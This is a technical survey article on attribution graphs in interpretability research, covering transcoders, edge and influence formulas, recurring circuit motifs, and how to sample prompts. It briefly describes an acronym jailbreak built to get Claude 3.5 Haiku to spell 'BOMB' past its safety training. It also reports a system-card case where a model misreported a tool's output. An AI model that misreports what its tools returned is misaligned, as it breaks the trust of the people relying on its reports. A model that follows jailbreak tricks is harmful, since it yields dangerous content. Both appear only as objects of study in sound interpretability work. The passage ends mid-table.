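# Recurring motifs across attribution graphs built on arbitrary prompts

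## Attribution graphs, and what it means for a pattern to recur in them

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to reach one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are units that are active on few inputs and often represent a recognisable concept. Its edges show the direct effect of one node on another. The AI company Anthropic published the method in its present form in two companion papers in March 2025, and other groups have since rebuilt it for open models. People who trace many graphs report patterns that recur on very different prompts, such as a two-hop lookup or a default response that contrary evidence switches off. It is an open question whether these patterns are real categories in the model's computation or only resemblances that people notice.

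### From neurons to features

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention layers move information between positions, so the computation at the word "sport" can use information computed at the earlier word "Jordan". An attention layer contains several heads. One part of each head determines which earlier positions it takes information from (its attention pattern), and another determines what it copies from them. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at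 the final position into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

For years, most researchers thought the obvious approach, reading such a computation neuron by neuron, was hopeless because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no visible connection. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the first of the two Anthropic papers, calls the mismatch between neurons and concepts a major obstacle, especially in language models.

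That view is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its own famous examples. He estimates from preliminary audits of one open model that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another open model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, with measurements on 23 open models. In these measurements,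 larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Graphs built on neurons may therefore be too large to read even if the individual neurons are readable. Existing catalogues of graph patterns use learned features, although Ameisen and colleagues point out that the rest of their procedure would also run on raw neurons.

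The learned features come from a transcoder, a second model trained to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units than the layer has neurons, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already used such features in 2024 to trace circuits, with a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the feature activations there, and ŷ(ℓ) for the transcoder's estimate of what the MLP at that layer puts out. Then

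a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix of layer ℓ and each D is a decoder matrix from one layer to another. The function JumpReLU lets a number through unchanged if it lies above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, summed over the layers, together with the penalty on active features.

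Cross-layer transcoders let a feature write to many layers because models often repeat the same features across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced all of them to features in the first layer. This makes the graph much simpler, but it also means the number of steps in a graph depends partly on the kind of transcoder used.

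The replacement model is a rough copy of the original that uses the transcoder's estimates in place of every MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model, using ten million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of test prompts. Errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which adds error nodes at every layer and position to restore exactly what the transcoder missed. It also fixes the attention patterns, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its numbers, at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. Its internal values and output then match the original's exactly for that prompt.

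Agreement of this sort is guaranteed, because the error nodes make up any difference, however large. It does not show whether the original model reaches its output by the same steps. To test that, researchers raise, lower or swap feature activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

### What an edge measures

With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is each feature's own threshold. One number then captures how strongly a source feature s can act on a later target feature t. This is the virtual weight w(s→t), the change in t's input for each unit of activation in s. It adds up all the linear routes from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, both those that run straight along the residual stream and those that pass through attention heads. The weight of the edge in the graph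 is the source's activation times this virtual weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

A feature's preactivation h(t) is the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. It equals the sum of the feature's incoming edges:

h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all nodes s that feed into t

This is because, with the nonlinear parts out of the way, the preactivation is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the residual stream at t's position. The residual stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding, the output of earlier features, the error terms, and whatever attention has carried over from other positions. The preactivation is therefore the sum of the encoder vector's dot products with each of these parts, and each of those dot products is one edge.

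As an example with invented numbers, suppose t has three inputs. One feature with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5 gives an edge of 2.0. Another, with activation 3 and virtual weight −0.2, gives an edge of −0.6, which is inhibitory because it is negative. A token embedding, which has no activation to multiply by, adds 0.3. These sum to a preactivation of 1.7. If the threshold is 1, t is active, with a value of 1.7. Without the first input, the sum would be −0.3 and t would be inactive.

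A full graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings at the bottom, candidate output tokens at the top, and active features and error nodes in between. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there without explanation.

### A small graph: the acronym prompt

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with a fictional organisation, so the model cannot have memorised its acronym. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it continued with "DAG". Its tokenizer marks capitals with a separate caps-lock token, so "DAG" is a single token and one graph covers the whole answer.

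A raw attribution graph can have millions of edges even on a short prompt, so researchers prune the weak edges and group features that play the same role into supernodes. For example, three features on the word "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. They can be grouped because only the initial D matters in this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same targets.

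The remaining graph has three main paths. The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote D as the first letter, A as the second and G as the third. These feed a group that promotes "DAG" as a whole, and that group feeds the output. Each group also has a direct edge to the output. Two other groups also promote the answer, one active inside acronyms in general and one active on an N that begins an acronym, which fits a prompt that already contains the N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the method cannot show because it takes them as given.

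They then tested this account in the original model by setting the features of one group at a time to the negative of their usual activation. Inhibiting the features for a word weakened the features for that word's initial. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened a group that promotes "DA" at the start of the answer, as expected if both feed that group. This is good evidence for the coarse structure but weaker evidence for individual edges, because the interventions moved whole groups of features together, and for each intervention the researchers picked the range of layers with the largest effect on the output.

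### A record of one run

The acronym graph shows how the model wrote "DAG", not how it writes acronyms in general. In an August 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces", the term programmers use for the log of a single run. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it can't directly show how the model adds any two numbers.

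This follows from the edge formula. The activation a(s) is measured on this prompt, and the part of the virtual weight that passes through attention depends on where the heads attended on this prompt. The error nodes are also specific to this prompt. Replacing "Digital" with "Regional" removes the D features and all their edges. The graph also leaves out every inactive feature, even one that is inactive only because another feature suppressed it, and that suppression may have decided the output.

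The part of the virtual weight that runs straight along the residual stream stays the same from prompt to prompt, because it depends only on the trained vectors. Interference makes it hard to read the general algorithm off these fixed weights without looking at single runs. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, and two features that are never active together may have a large weight that has no effect on what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of its partners had no clear link to games. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together gave a more sensible list, but this method handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active alongside it. In August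 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson were still working out how to tell interference from useful weights in a one-layer transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*).

Researchers have come closest to a general claim with addition. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. To see what the graph's features do on other problems, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid. They found "lookup table" features, each active for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed other features that represent properties of the sum. The grid also helped the researchers correct mistakes, such as a "6 + 9" feature that they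 had thought, from text examples alone, detected sums ending in 5. Hardly any other domain allows an exhaustive grid, so general claims elsewhere have to rest on many separate graphs and some way of deciding whether two graphs contain the same thing.

### Three senses of "the same pattern"

In the strictest sense, a pattern recurs when the same features appear again with the same edges between them. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the second Anthropic paper, that features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for arithmetic problems are also active in very different texts that require addition. But they regard shared features as only a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises, because a transcoder may split one concept into several features, and two prompts may then use the same mechanism through different features. This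 strict definition also cannot be applied directly across models, because each transcoder learns its own features.

In a looser sense, a pattern recurs when nodes connect in the same way, regardless of what they represent. A pattern defined this way is a wiring motif. In the acronym graph, the "Digital" features act on the output both directly and through later features. Lindsey and colleagues found the same triangle of connections when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The "Texas" features promote the answer directly and also through features that promote saying "Austin".

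A pattern recurs in the third sense, as a role motif, if its nodes play the same roles on both prompts, whatever the subject and however many features fill each role. For example, both graphs might have one node that supplies a default, another that carries evidence against it and a third that suppresses the default. This sense comes closest to what people usually mean when they say that a model "does the same thing" in two places, but it also depends most on human judgement, because somebody has to assign the roles.

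Two graphs can match in one of the three senses and differ in another, as a second acronym shows. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt designed to get past Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training, which told the model to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". As in the "DAG" graph, features for each word lead to features that promote its initial. But here each initial affects the output separately, and the whole word "BOMB" never appears in the model's internal representations before the model writes it. The two graphs match by role, at least as far as the step from word to initial. They differ in wiring, since only the first has a node where the letters meet, and they share no features, because they come from different models. The triangles in the "DAG" and "Austin" graphs have the same wiring but different roles, since one computation concerns spelling and the other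 geography. A claim that a motif recurs therefore has to specify the kind of sameness, and the criteria for each kind need working out in detail.

The word "motif" comes from biology. In the early 2000s, Uri Alon's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute borrowed it from the analysis of genetic sequences and applied it to the network of genes that regulate one another in the bacterium *E. coli*. The laboratory found that much of this network consists of repeated copies of three small wiring patterns. *Network motifs*, the laboratory's short account, defines a motif as a basic interaction pattern that recurs much more often than in random networks. It also reports experiments that tied each motif to a function, such as filtering a signal or speeding up a response.

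Interpretability researchers have used the word "motif" more loosely. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped to find "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks" in small transformers that would carry over to large ones, but they didn't require these patterns to occur more often than chance would produce. Lindsey and colleagues identify their triangle with the coherent feedforward loop, a pattern in Alon's classification. The two have the same shape, but that doesn't establish whether the loop appears in attribution graphs more often than expected by chance.

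### Human tasks, candidate motifs and the first catalogue

People sort prompts by tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall, poetry and refusal, but training doesn't require a language model's computation to be divided the same way. The model might use a few patterns across many tasks and combine several of them in a single task.

There is some evidence that one pattern can appear in many tasks and that one task can involve several patterns. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads over a broad range of text and concluded that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One mechanism, which Anthropic researchers had first studied as a way of picking answers to multiple-choice questions, also selects things in many other kinds of text. This evidence concerns attention heads, so it applies to attribution graphs only by analogy. Lindsey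 and colleagues describe a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, on which one path leads from the player's name to basketball and another leads from the word "sport" to sports in general. They found parallel paths of this kind on almost every prompt they studied. If computations do fall into groups fixed by how the model works rather than by the tasks people name, those groups are model-native categories, and recurring motifs are the obvious candidates for them.

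Three patterns are the best candidates for recurring motifs so far. In multi-hop lookup, the model retrieves one fact and uses it to retrieve another, as when Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin. In planning ahead, features for a word that comes later in the text are active early and influence the words leading up to it. For example, "rabbit" features are active at the line break before a line of verse that will end in "rabbit". In a default-and-inhibit circuit, a response such as declining to answer is active unless something else, such as a familiar name, suppresses it.

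Lindsey and colleagues also compiled the first catalogue of structures common to many graphs, a list of ten near the end of their paper. Some entries concern overall shape. Paths usually start at features for particular tokens, pass through more abstract ones and end at features that promote particular outputs. Edges often skip many layers. The last token position tends to have nodes at every layer, while earlier positions have them only at the early layers, which suggests that attention fetches most of the information it needs in the early layers. The list also includes the triangle, under the name "convergent paths and shortcuts", and default circuits. Other entries describe single features or positions: a feature that stays active over a run of neighbouring tokens, line breaks and full stops that hold important information, and a feature for Texas law and government that serves as "Texas"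 on the Dallas prompt. Another entry covers late-layer features that lower the probability of the token the model is about to produce, which Lindsey and colleagues suspect regulate the model's confidence. The tenth is "boring" circuits, such as the many features on an addition prompt that indicate only that the text is about numbers.

The catalogue is a valuable guide to what to look for, but it has obvious gaps as a survey. It mixes the senses of sameness, since one entry describes wiring, another roles and a third properties of individual features. Multi-hop lookup and planning have no entries, and the evidence for them comes from separate case studies. At least one entry depends partly on the tool, because cross-layer transcoders make long edges more prominent, as Lindsey and colleagues note. The list gives no frequencies, only words such as "often" and "several instances". The entry on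 boring circuits suggests that a plain count of recurring patterns might well rank the least informative ones highest.

The researchers chose the prompts for the graphs behind the list. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases existence proofs and a biased sample. By August 2025, users of Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs, according to the five-organisation review by Lindsey and colleagues. But those users also picked their own prompts, so the share of their graphs containing a motif would mostly reflect what they wanted to look at.

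## Choosing the prompts

To measure how often a motif occurs, a researcher needs a rule for picking prompts that doesn't depend on what the graphs contain. The rule selects from a sampling frame, the collection of texts and target tokens that a survey draws on. Each measured frequency is specific to its frame, and the frames in use differ enough to give very different frequencies.

### Prompts that people chose

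Most published graphs come from prompts that people wrote hoping to see something interesting. Ameisen and colleagues designed their basic prompts to test abilities such as factual recall, analogy, arithmetic and using several languages. In one, the model has to give the opposite of "hot", and in another it has to continue "7 14 21 28 35". Prompts like these are short and have one right answer, often a single token long. They suit a method that traces one token at a time, but they over-represent lookups with a nameable result. Few published graphs use ordinary prose, where the author might have chosen any of several next words.

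Later work often reuses the same prompts. The open-source library circuit-tracer offers 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) lists them all. Three are for prompts to name Michael Jordan's sport, in English, French and Spanish, and three are for analogies that begin with Mexico. Five of the prompts match ones from Ameisen and colleagues almost word for word. A motif that appears in both collections has recurred across models, but the prompts in the second collection were not chosen independently of the first.

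Templates produce prompts in bulk. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 on the pattern of "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their automatic labelling found the intermediate step in 97 of the graphs. This shows that the method works on prompts that should require a two-hop lookup, which is a useful check before applying it elsewhere. It doesn't show how often the model does two-hop lookups in general, because every prompt built from the template calls for one.

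More prompts from the same template do not show whether a motif recurs in other kinds of prompts. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning to test whether mistakes can be detected from the graph's shape. They used Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and mathematical word problems, and generated 10,000 expressions at nearly every level of difficulty for the first two. The signs of error differed between kinds of problem, so a pattern that is reliable within one family may not carry over to another. They also discarded every step after the first mistake, which made the labels cleaner but excluded any motif that appears only when a model builds on its own error.

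Some researchers choose prompts by concept instead. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) pools graphs from 100 prompts for each labelled concept, such as toxicity or sentiment, and reports that the features most predictive of the concept appear 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is good evidence that features recur across prompts that share a concept, but it leaves open whether anything recurs across unrelated prompts.

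The thousands of graphs that users have made on Neuronpedia probably cover more subjects than any of these sets. But in their five-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues offer newcomers a video course and encourage them to make their own graphs, so the collection may contain many repeats of famous examples. It is therefore more useful for finding uncatalogued motifs than for counting known ones.

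### Running text

Ameisen and colleagues also needed prompts that weren't written for their study, to test how much of a model's behaviour their graphs capture. They took short sequences at random from the Pile, a large open collection of training text, excluding its books. They used only 260 sequences because graphs take a lot of computation, and they didn't count motifs in the graphs.

Prompts drawn at random from training text over-represent whatever kinds of text are most common in the corpus. Of the five random examples that Ameisen and colleagues print, three read like patents (one is "the optical fiber 104 is optically", with the target "coupled") and one reads like film dialogue. A motif that helps the model predict patent boilerplate could therefore look like a general pattern in the model's computation.

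Wikipedia is tidier and narrower. Its many names, dates and definitions favour factual recall. It has little dialogue or verse, so a survey of Wikipedia has little chance of finding a planned rhyme. The survey also can't find the circuits behind refusals, because Wikipedia has no users making requests.

### Conversations and agent transcripts

People mostly use language models in chats, and increasingly as agents with tools, so real transcripts would be a more relevant source of prompts for many purposes. Researchers have built attribution graphs on both chat and agent transcripts, but not to count motifs.

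Length is the main obstacle, since an ordinary graph has nodes for every token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduce the number of nodes by averaging the model's internal state over each turn of a conversation and learning features from the averages. They estimate that this takes a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens from 128,000 nodes to about 5,000. They built graphs for 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, 100 each with two, four and six turns. In each graph they tested the 40 strongest edges between layers by intervention. The edge weights agreed substantially with the measured effects, though less well in longer conversations. The one graph they interpret in detail comes from a 14-turn conversation in which the model goes from refusing to complying to repeating itself.

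The 300 conversations come close to a usable sampling frame for chat, but the averaging hides some motifs. Each node covers a whole turn, so the graph cannot show planning in which a word is active early in a sentence and shapes the words leading up to it.

For agents, the clearest example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6. An automated audit had found that the model sometimes misreported what a tool returned. In one case the tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, as the tool's result. The attribution graph contained two competing mechanisms, one attending to the tool's result and the other to an answer the model had computed while reading the question. Anthropic applied the method to "some transcripts of interest", which makes sense for an investigation, but transcripts chosen because they were already interesting cannot be used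 to estimate how often a motif occurs.

Surveys of motifs would benefit from reporting hand-picked and randomly picked examples separately, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did in *Would This Change Your Answer*. They studied transcripts at scale without attribution graphs, having one model screen another's responses for unexpected behaviour and then test what caused it by editing the prompts. They published four hand-picked investigations and, separately, 20 picked at random, so readers can see how much the best examples overstate the quality of the rest.

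### The target token is part of the sample

Each graph covers one position in a text, so a survey samples positions as well as texts. A 100-token passage could produce about 100 different graphs, many of them about an article such as "the", a comma or the second half of a word.

The researcher also has to choose what to trace back from at that position. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for describing graphs automatically, starts from the sum of the scores of the five most likely tokens and keeps the neurons that contribute enough to that sum. A neuron that raises one of the five scores by as much as it lowers another contributes nothing to the sum and is dropped. If a default response and its rival are both among the five, this choice could hide the inhibition that a search for default-and-inhibit circuits is meant to find.

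Most surveys would also filter the target tokens, because a graph takes as much work for a dull token as for an interesting one. Ameisen and colleagues removed tokens they called "boring" by keeping only those that the model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. Patel and colleagues used nearly the same rule on Wikipedia. They also excluded punctuation, short word fragments, stop words (very common words such as "the"), and prompts whose last word makes a grammatical word almost certain to come next. Only a few percent of the positions they considered passed these filters.

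These filters change which computations a survey can find:

- The ceiling on confidence removes what the model knows best, including memorised quotations and familiar facts. If a model gives "Austin" a probability of 95% on the Dallas prompt, the standard example of a two-hop lookup fails the test.
- Keeping only correct predictions removes hallucinations, and with them the cases in which a model wrongly suppresses its default of declining to answer. In running text, "correct" also means matching the author's word, so a perfectly sensible alternative counts as an error.
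- Excluding stop words and punctuation removes much of the model's grammatical work. It still lets through stock phrases. The published examples include "future deep", which continues with "space", and "in terms of global", which continues with "warming".

The filter passes so few positions that it limits what even a well-run survey can conclude. Suppose that 3% of positions pass and that a motif appears in 20% of those. The motif could then be present at anywhere from 0.6% of all positions, if it appears at none of the rejected ones, to 97.6%, if it appears at all of them. The survey can't narrow this range without graphs from some of the rejected positions.

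Arora and colleagues used no filter in one experiment. They took 100 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, cut each to 128 tokens, and computed every neuron's contribution to the actual next token at every position. More than half the time, the strongest contributor in the model's first layer was at an earlier token than the one from which the model was predicting. They did not build full graphs, but the experiment is a useful precedent for sampling positions without filtering.

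### A thousand Wikipedia graphs

Patel and colleagues have come closest so far to a survey of arbitrary prompts, in an exploration at the end of their paper. They collected 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, half of them with the preceding sentence for context, and built a graph for each on Gemma-2-2B. They pruned the graphs heavily, to roughly 40 to 80 nodes each, then used GPT-5 mini to describe the features and group them into supernodes for about five cents a graph. Fully annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

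Patel and colleagues first searched Wikipedia for topics in six broad areas, such as neuroscience, the Ottoman Empire and jazz, and then added random pages. They allowed up to five prompts per article.

A second model, GPT-5.4, scored every graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities: a hidden intermediate concept or chain of steps, several candidate outputs computed in parallel, abstraction from the prompt's wording, an unexpected mechanism, and any other notable structure. Patel and colleagues used the scores to narrow the 1,000 graphs to ten, reviewed those themselves and presented two. In one, features for rivers are active before the model completes "the North" with "Fork", which may be a case of planning ahead. In the other, the model completes "La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best" with "Animated", and the graph has separate supernodes for several award categories that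 could have followed.

This is a good way to find curiosities, and Patel and colleagues present it as a proof of concept for that purpose, but it doesn't measure frequency. Under the scoring instructions, the model gives a low mark for mechanism when the supernodes are the ones a person would have guessed, so a common, predictable motif would tend to rank low. The instructions also illustrate the other qualities with published findings such as the Dallas prompt, which biases the search towards results that resemble known examples. The manual review covered only the ten finalists, so the figure of two in a thousand reflects how strict the selection was. The other 990 may contain hundreds of two-hop lookups or almost none.

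Patel and colleagues have released their code and data, so someone could get a real count of motifs by drawing a few hundred of the 1,000 graphs at random, ignoring the interest scores, and checking each graph against a fixed list. No larger set of attribution graphs on unselected text seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### How many graphs

Suppose a motif is present at a share p of the positions in a frame, and a survey draws n positions independently. Each draw misses the motif with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

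P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding a motif at least once, a survey needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) graphs, where p is the fraction of positions at which the motif is present. For a motif present at 1% of positions, this is 298.07, so the survey needs 299 graphs. The table also gives the chances for surveys the size of the Pile sample and the Wikipedia set.

| Prevalence of the motif | Graphs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance with 260 graphs | Chance with 1,000 graphs |
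|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 73% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23% | 63% |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the prevalence of a motif that never appears in the sample. If 299 random graphs contain no example of the motif, its prevalence in the sampling frame is very probably below 1%. For n graphs, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

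These numbers are optimistic because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that a motif is visible whenever it is present, but many graphs are too unclear to read. If only a quarter of the graphs that contain a 1% motif show it clearly, its visible prevalence is 0.25%, and the survey needs 1,197 graphs. The second is that the draws are independent, but five prompts from one article on jazz share names, topic and style, and are likely to share features too. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts per article and r is the correlation between them. With five per article and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 556 independent ones. Taking one position per document avoids this problem, and text is much easier to obtain than graphs.

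### Strata and weights

Under simple random sampling, most of the graphs come from the most common kinds of text. Stratified sampling divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number of positions from each.

Take an invented frame of chat transcripts in which 90% of positions are ordinary continuations, 8% fall in answers about named people or things, and 2% fall in replies to requests that the model might refuse. A simple random sample of 300 would include about six positions of the last kind. A stratified survey could draw 100 from each. Suppose it finds a default-and-inhibit circuit in 2 of the ordinary continuations, 40 of the answers about names and 60 of the replies to doubtful requests. That makes 102 graphs out of 300, or 34%, but the figure is meaningless as a prevalence because the survey deliberately took too many of the rare cases. To correct for this, multiply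 the rate in each stratum by the stratum's share of the frame and add up the results:

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.062

The estimated prevalence in this example is 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. This is hardly more precise than a simple random sample, which would have a standard error of 1.4 points. But the survey now has 100 graphs to compare in the rare strata instead of about six.

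To reweight the results, the researcher has to know each stratum's share of the frame, which requires a classifier and a large batch of text but no graphs. Every position must also have some chance of selection, because reweighting can't recover positions that a filter has excluded. The filters on target tokens would therefore do less harm if they were used to define strata instead. A survey could then draw most of its graphs from uncertain content words and still include some confident, mistaken and grammatical predictions.

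Stratifying by human categories, such as "answers about named people", doesn't bias the estimate of a motif's overall frequency if the strata are weighted correctly, even though the survey is meant to test whether motifs follow such categories. A researcher who would rather avoid these categories can stratify by the model's confidence in its prediction, which takes only an ordinary run of the model to measure.

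The weights also show how the prevalence estimate depends on the sampling frame. If the three strata made up 50%, 40% and 10% of another set of transcripts, the same 300 graphs would imply a prevalence of 23%, assuming the rate within each stratum stayed the same.

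## Building, pruning and labelling graphs so that they can be compared

After choosing prompts for a survey, researchers have to turn each one into a labelled graph small enough to read. They must decide how much of the graph to discard, which features to treat as one node and what to call each node. If these decisions vary from prompt to prompt, they can create misleading similarities or differences between graphs that don't reflect what the model did.

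### How much a node matters

An edge shows only the direct effect of one node on another. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues also count effects that pass through other nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for the target node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source:

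A[t, s] = |A(s→t)| / Σ |A(u→t)|, summed over all nodes u that feed into t

Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of paths with two edges, multiplying again gives those with three, and so on. The influence matrix B adds them all up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because no path in an attribution graph loops back on itself. Each entry B[t, s] is the total strength of all the paths from s to t, and the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the calculation averages their rows, weighted by the model's probabilities. (The published pseudocode multiplies the matrix the other way round, which would give every node an influence of zero.)

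As an example with invented numbers, take a source S, two intermediate features P and Q, and an output O:

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| S → P | 2 | 1 |
| S → Q | 3 | 0.75 |
| P → Q | −1 | 0.25 |
| S → O | 1 | 0.2 |
| P → O | 2 | 0.4 |
| Q → O | 2 | 0.4 |

S reaches O by four paths. The direct edge contributes 0.2, the path through P contributes 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, the path through Q contributes 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the path through P and then Q contributes 1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. These sum to an influence of 1, as expected, because everything in this graph starts at S. P has an influence of 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, and Q has 0.4. S has the weakest direct edge to O, so direct edges alone would rank it as the least important of the three.

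There is some evidence that a feature's influence reflects its actual effect on the model's output. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the output changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

Influence has no sign, however. P inhibits Q, so the path from S through P and Q works against the output, but it still adds 0.1 to the influence of S. Ameisen and colleagues mention a simpler variant that sets negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. A survey that includes inhibitory motifs should avoid this variant, because it would ignore the edge from P to Q. Even with absolute values, the original weights are needed to tell whether a node promoted or suppressed the output.

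### Completeness and replacement

Real graphs also have error nodes. If an error node adds 4 to the input of Q and the other edges stay the same, half of Q's input is unexplained. The influence of S falls to 0.8, and the error node has the other 0.2.

Two scores summarise gaps of this kind. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes, so here it is 0.8. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence, with the output itself counting as 1. In the example, P now has an influence of 0.45 and Q still has 0.4, so completeness is

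(1 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.45 + 0.4) = 0.89

Completeness is a more lenient score than replacement. A well-explained step counts towards completeness even if the path ends in an error node further back, whereas only paths without error nodes count towards replacement. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. Paths in per-layer graphs are longer, so they are more likely to contain an error node.

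Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, report completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 on two small open models. Such scores depend on the prompts as well as the transcoder, so they are hard to compare between papers. Within one survey, they are very useful for identifying graphs with too many gaps to count as evidence that a motif is absent.

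Excluding graphs with low scores would bias the survey, though. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, so a minimum score would mostly remove unusual prompts. It is better to keep such graphs in the survey and record them as unreadable.

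### One pruning rule for every graph

Pruning uses the same influence calculation. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence, and keep the top edges that make up 98% of the total. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They say they picked the thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph readable.

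They use one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", to show the effect of the node threshold. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
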